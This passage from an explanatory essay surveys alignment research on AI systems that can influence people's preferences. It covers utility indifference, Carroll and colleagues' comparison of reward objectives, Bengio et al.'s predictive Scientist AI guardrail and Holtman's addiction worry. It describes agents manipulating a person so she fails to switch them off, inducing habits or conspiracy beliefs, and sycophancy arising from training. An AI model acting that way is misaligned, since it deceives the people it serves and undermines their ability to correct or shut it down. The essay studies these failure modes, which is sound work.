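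Under utility indifference, an agent receives a compensating reward when people change its goal with a new instruction, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the instruction. This removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction but gives it no reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case where an indifferent agent manipulates a person, who then sometimes fails to switch it off when she should. Her average utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

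Under the counterfactual version, the assistant would serve the preferences Ada would have expressed if it had never existed, so it could not gain by influencing what she says. But after several years, the real Ada might have little in common with this hypothetical one. She might have taken up running and want her evenings free for it, for example. The assistant would still have to estimate what the hypothetical Ada would want and act on that.

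### Objectives for people who change

The counterfactual method requires somebody to choose one version of Ada as the authority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the possible choices. It represents a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a state θ, which can change over time and which the AI system can influence. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another.

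In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates this at −100, but would rate further exposure at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at the time of each exposure, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead makes him a conspiracy theorist.

How this case looks depends on the story attached to the numbers, which could also describe a woman who dreads swimming lessons and comes to love swimming. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a case's mathematical structure may not be enough to determine what the system should do.

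They compare eight objectives. To see how these would treat Ada, suppose one evening of nagging gives her the induced habit. Today she rates her varied evenings at 8 and evenings in the habit at 1. Once she has the habit, she would rate varied evenings at 2 and evenings in the habit at 10. Without the assistant, her preferences would not change.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each evening | What Ada's assistant does | Main weakness |
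|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that evening | Induces the habit if it plans for five evenings or more | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Induces the habit | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Leaves her alone | Can lock in her starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping her preferences improve |
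| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that evening, provided they develop as they would have without the assistant | Leaves her alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has that evening, looking one step ahead | Leaves her alone | Can still influence her, and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
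| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have | Leaves her alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

The figure of five evenings comes from comparing 8 × 5 = 40 with 1 + 4 × 10 = 41. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that cannot be undone. If the change would raise the person's long-run average rating above the highest possible without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

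Making a system plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. It rules out schemes that take many steps and makes slow schemes less worthwhile, but it also makes the system overlook long-term harms. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait because the user likes it at first, while one that looks further ahead predicts that the user will stop trusting its recommendations.

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences seems to remove the incentive to change them, since the new preferences are given no weight. This works for Ada in the table only because she starts with the varied life. If she bought the assistant during a low period when she wanted only to stay in, it would keep her in that state, and if she began to recover, it would try to reverse the recovery.

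The initial objective can also push someone away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one and would rate each further step at −10. An assistant that served his original ambition would turn him into a poet and then keep encouraging him, however miserable he was.

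Carroll and colleagues' own ParetoUD starts from a different idea. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU(policy, θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing, θ) for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that cannot be improved for one θ without becoming worse for another. The assistant could order paint for Ada if every version of her would be at least as happy with the paint as without it. It could not induce the habit, because today's Ada would object.

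The other seven objectives can all lead to policies that fail this test. ParetoUD is cautious because it gives every possible version of a person a veto. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, and in the swimming example, the woman would never get her lessons. A designer therefore has to either accept a system that often does nothing or decide which changes in people are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues think acceptable compromises may still be possible, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

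The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system is given every set of preferences and how each one develops. In practice, it would have to learn these as well. It would also need a clear definition of doing nothing, which is difficult for an assistant that already runs someone's diary.

Developers who use current training methods also choose among these objectives, usually without saying so. Training a recommender system with reinforcement learning to maximise clicks resembles the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Standard training on human comparisons resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, that affects their judgement. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models become sycophantic.

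### Systems that only predict

All of these agents choose actions for their effects, and some of the effects are on people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system that doesn't choose actions. This Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

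The estimate is supposed to account for uncertainty about which theory is correct. Suppose another assistant proposes to nag Ada into staying in. One theory, with a probability of 80%, gives this a 1% chance of harming her. A second theory, with a probability of 20%, gives it a 60% chance. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 12.8%. A guardrail with a limit of 5% would block the plan, but would have allowed it if it had used only the most probable theory.

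The argument for such a system is that it gains nothing from making Ada predictable, provided that it learns from a fixed record and doesn't choose its answers for their effects. It could predict that she would be easy to satisfy after a month of nagging and still have no tendency to nag her.

This depends on how people train and use the system. Selecting among many copies by their results could reintroduce the missing incentive, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A company could also ask the system to rate 1,000 plans for Ada's evenings, then carry out the highest-rated one. The predictor and company together would then pursue a goal, and choosing this way would favour plans that the predictor overrates. Zero-sum scoring of several predictors could discourage false forecasts, but not if they all made the same mistake.

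A guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Ada may not be dissatisfied next year with a habit the plan induced, even though she would object to it today. The predictor can be right about both, but someone else has to decide whether to block the plan based on her later dissatisfaction or her present objection.

Another proposal is to predict which action people will judge best in hindsight and take that action. Hindsight has advantages over a snap judgement. A patient who hated a treatment may be glad of it a year later, when she knows whether it worked. The system would also have a definite event to predict, and could compare its forecasts with what people eventually said.

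The problem with this proposal is that an action can change the people who will judge it. The proposal is close to Carroll and colleagues' final objective, under which manipulating Bob is best even for a system that plans only one step ahead. Similarly, Ada would rate the evening at 10 after one evening of nagging, but at 8 if the assistant left her alone. A system that correctly predicted both ratings and took the action with the higher one would nag her. More accurate prediction would make it better at finding actions that raise ratings by changing the person who gives them.

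The designer could ask someone whom the action has not changed to judge it. Ada could watch a full account of the evening beforehand, or her sister could review it afterwards. But her sister may not share her tastes, and Ada may not understand an experience she hasn't had. For example, someone who has never been to the opera can't easily tell whether she would be glad to have discovered it.

The AI researcher Koen Holtman has raised a related worry about agents that try to keep their model of human preferences accurate, which would be easiest if everyone were addicted to a drug. As with Ada's assistant, the danger arises only if the agent acts to improve the model's accuracy.

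*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa et al., 2024) proposes agents that learn a model of the world which includes other agents' models and preferences. As an illustration, it sketches a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which an agent acts cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others. That aim gives the agent a goal beyond accuracy, so it need not make people predictable to improve its forecasts.

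Holtman's drug could still be a problem if it also made people content, because it would then reduce the ill-being in the agent's model and make people's preferences easier to predict, and both effects would count in its favour. A designer could rule the drug out by judging it by the preferences people had before taking it, but the same rule would count against curing an addict who does not yet want to be cured.
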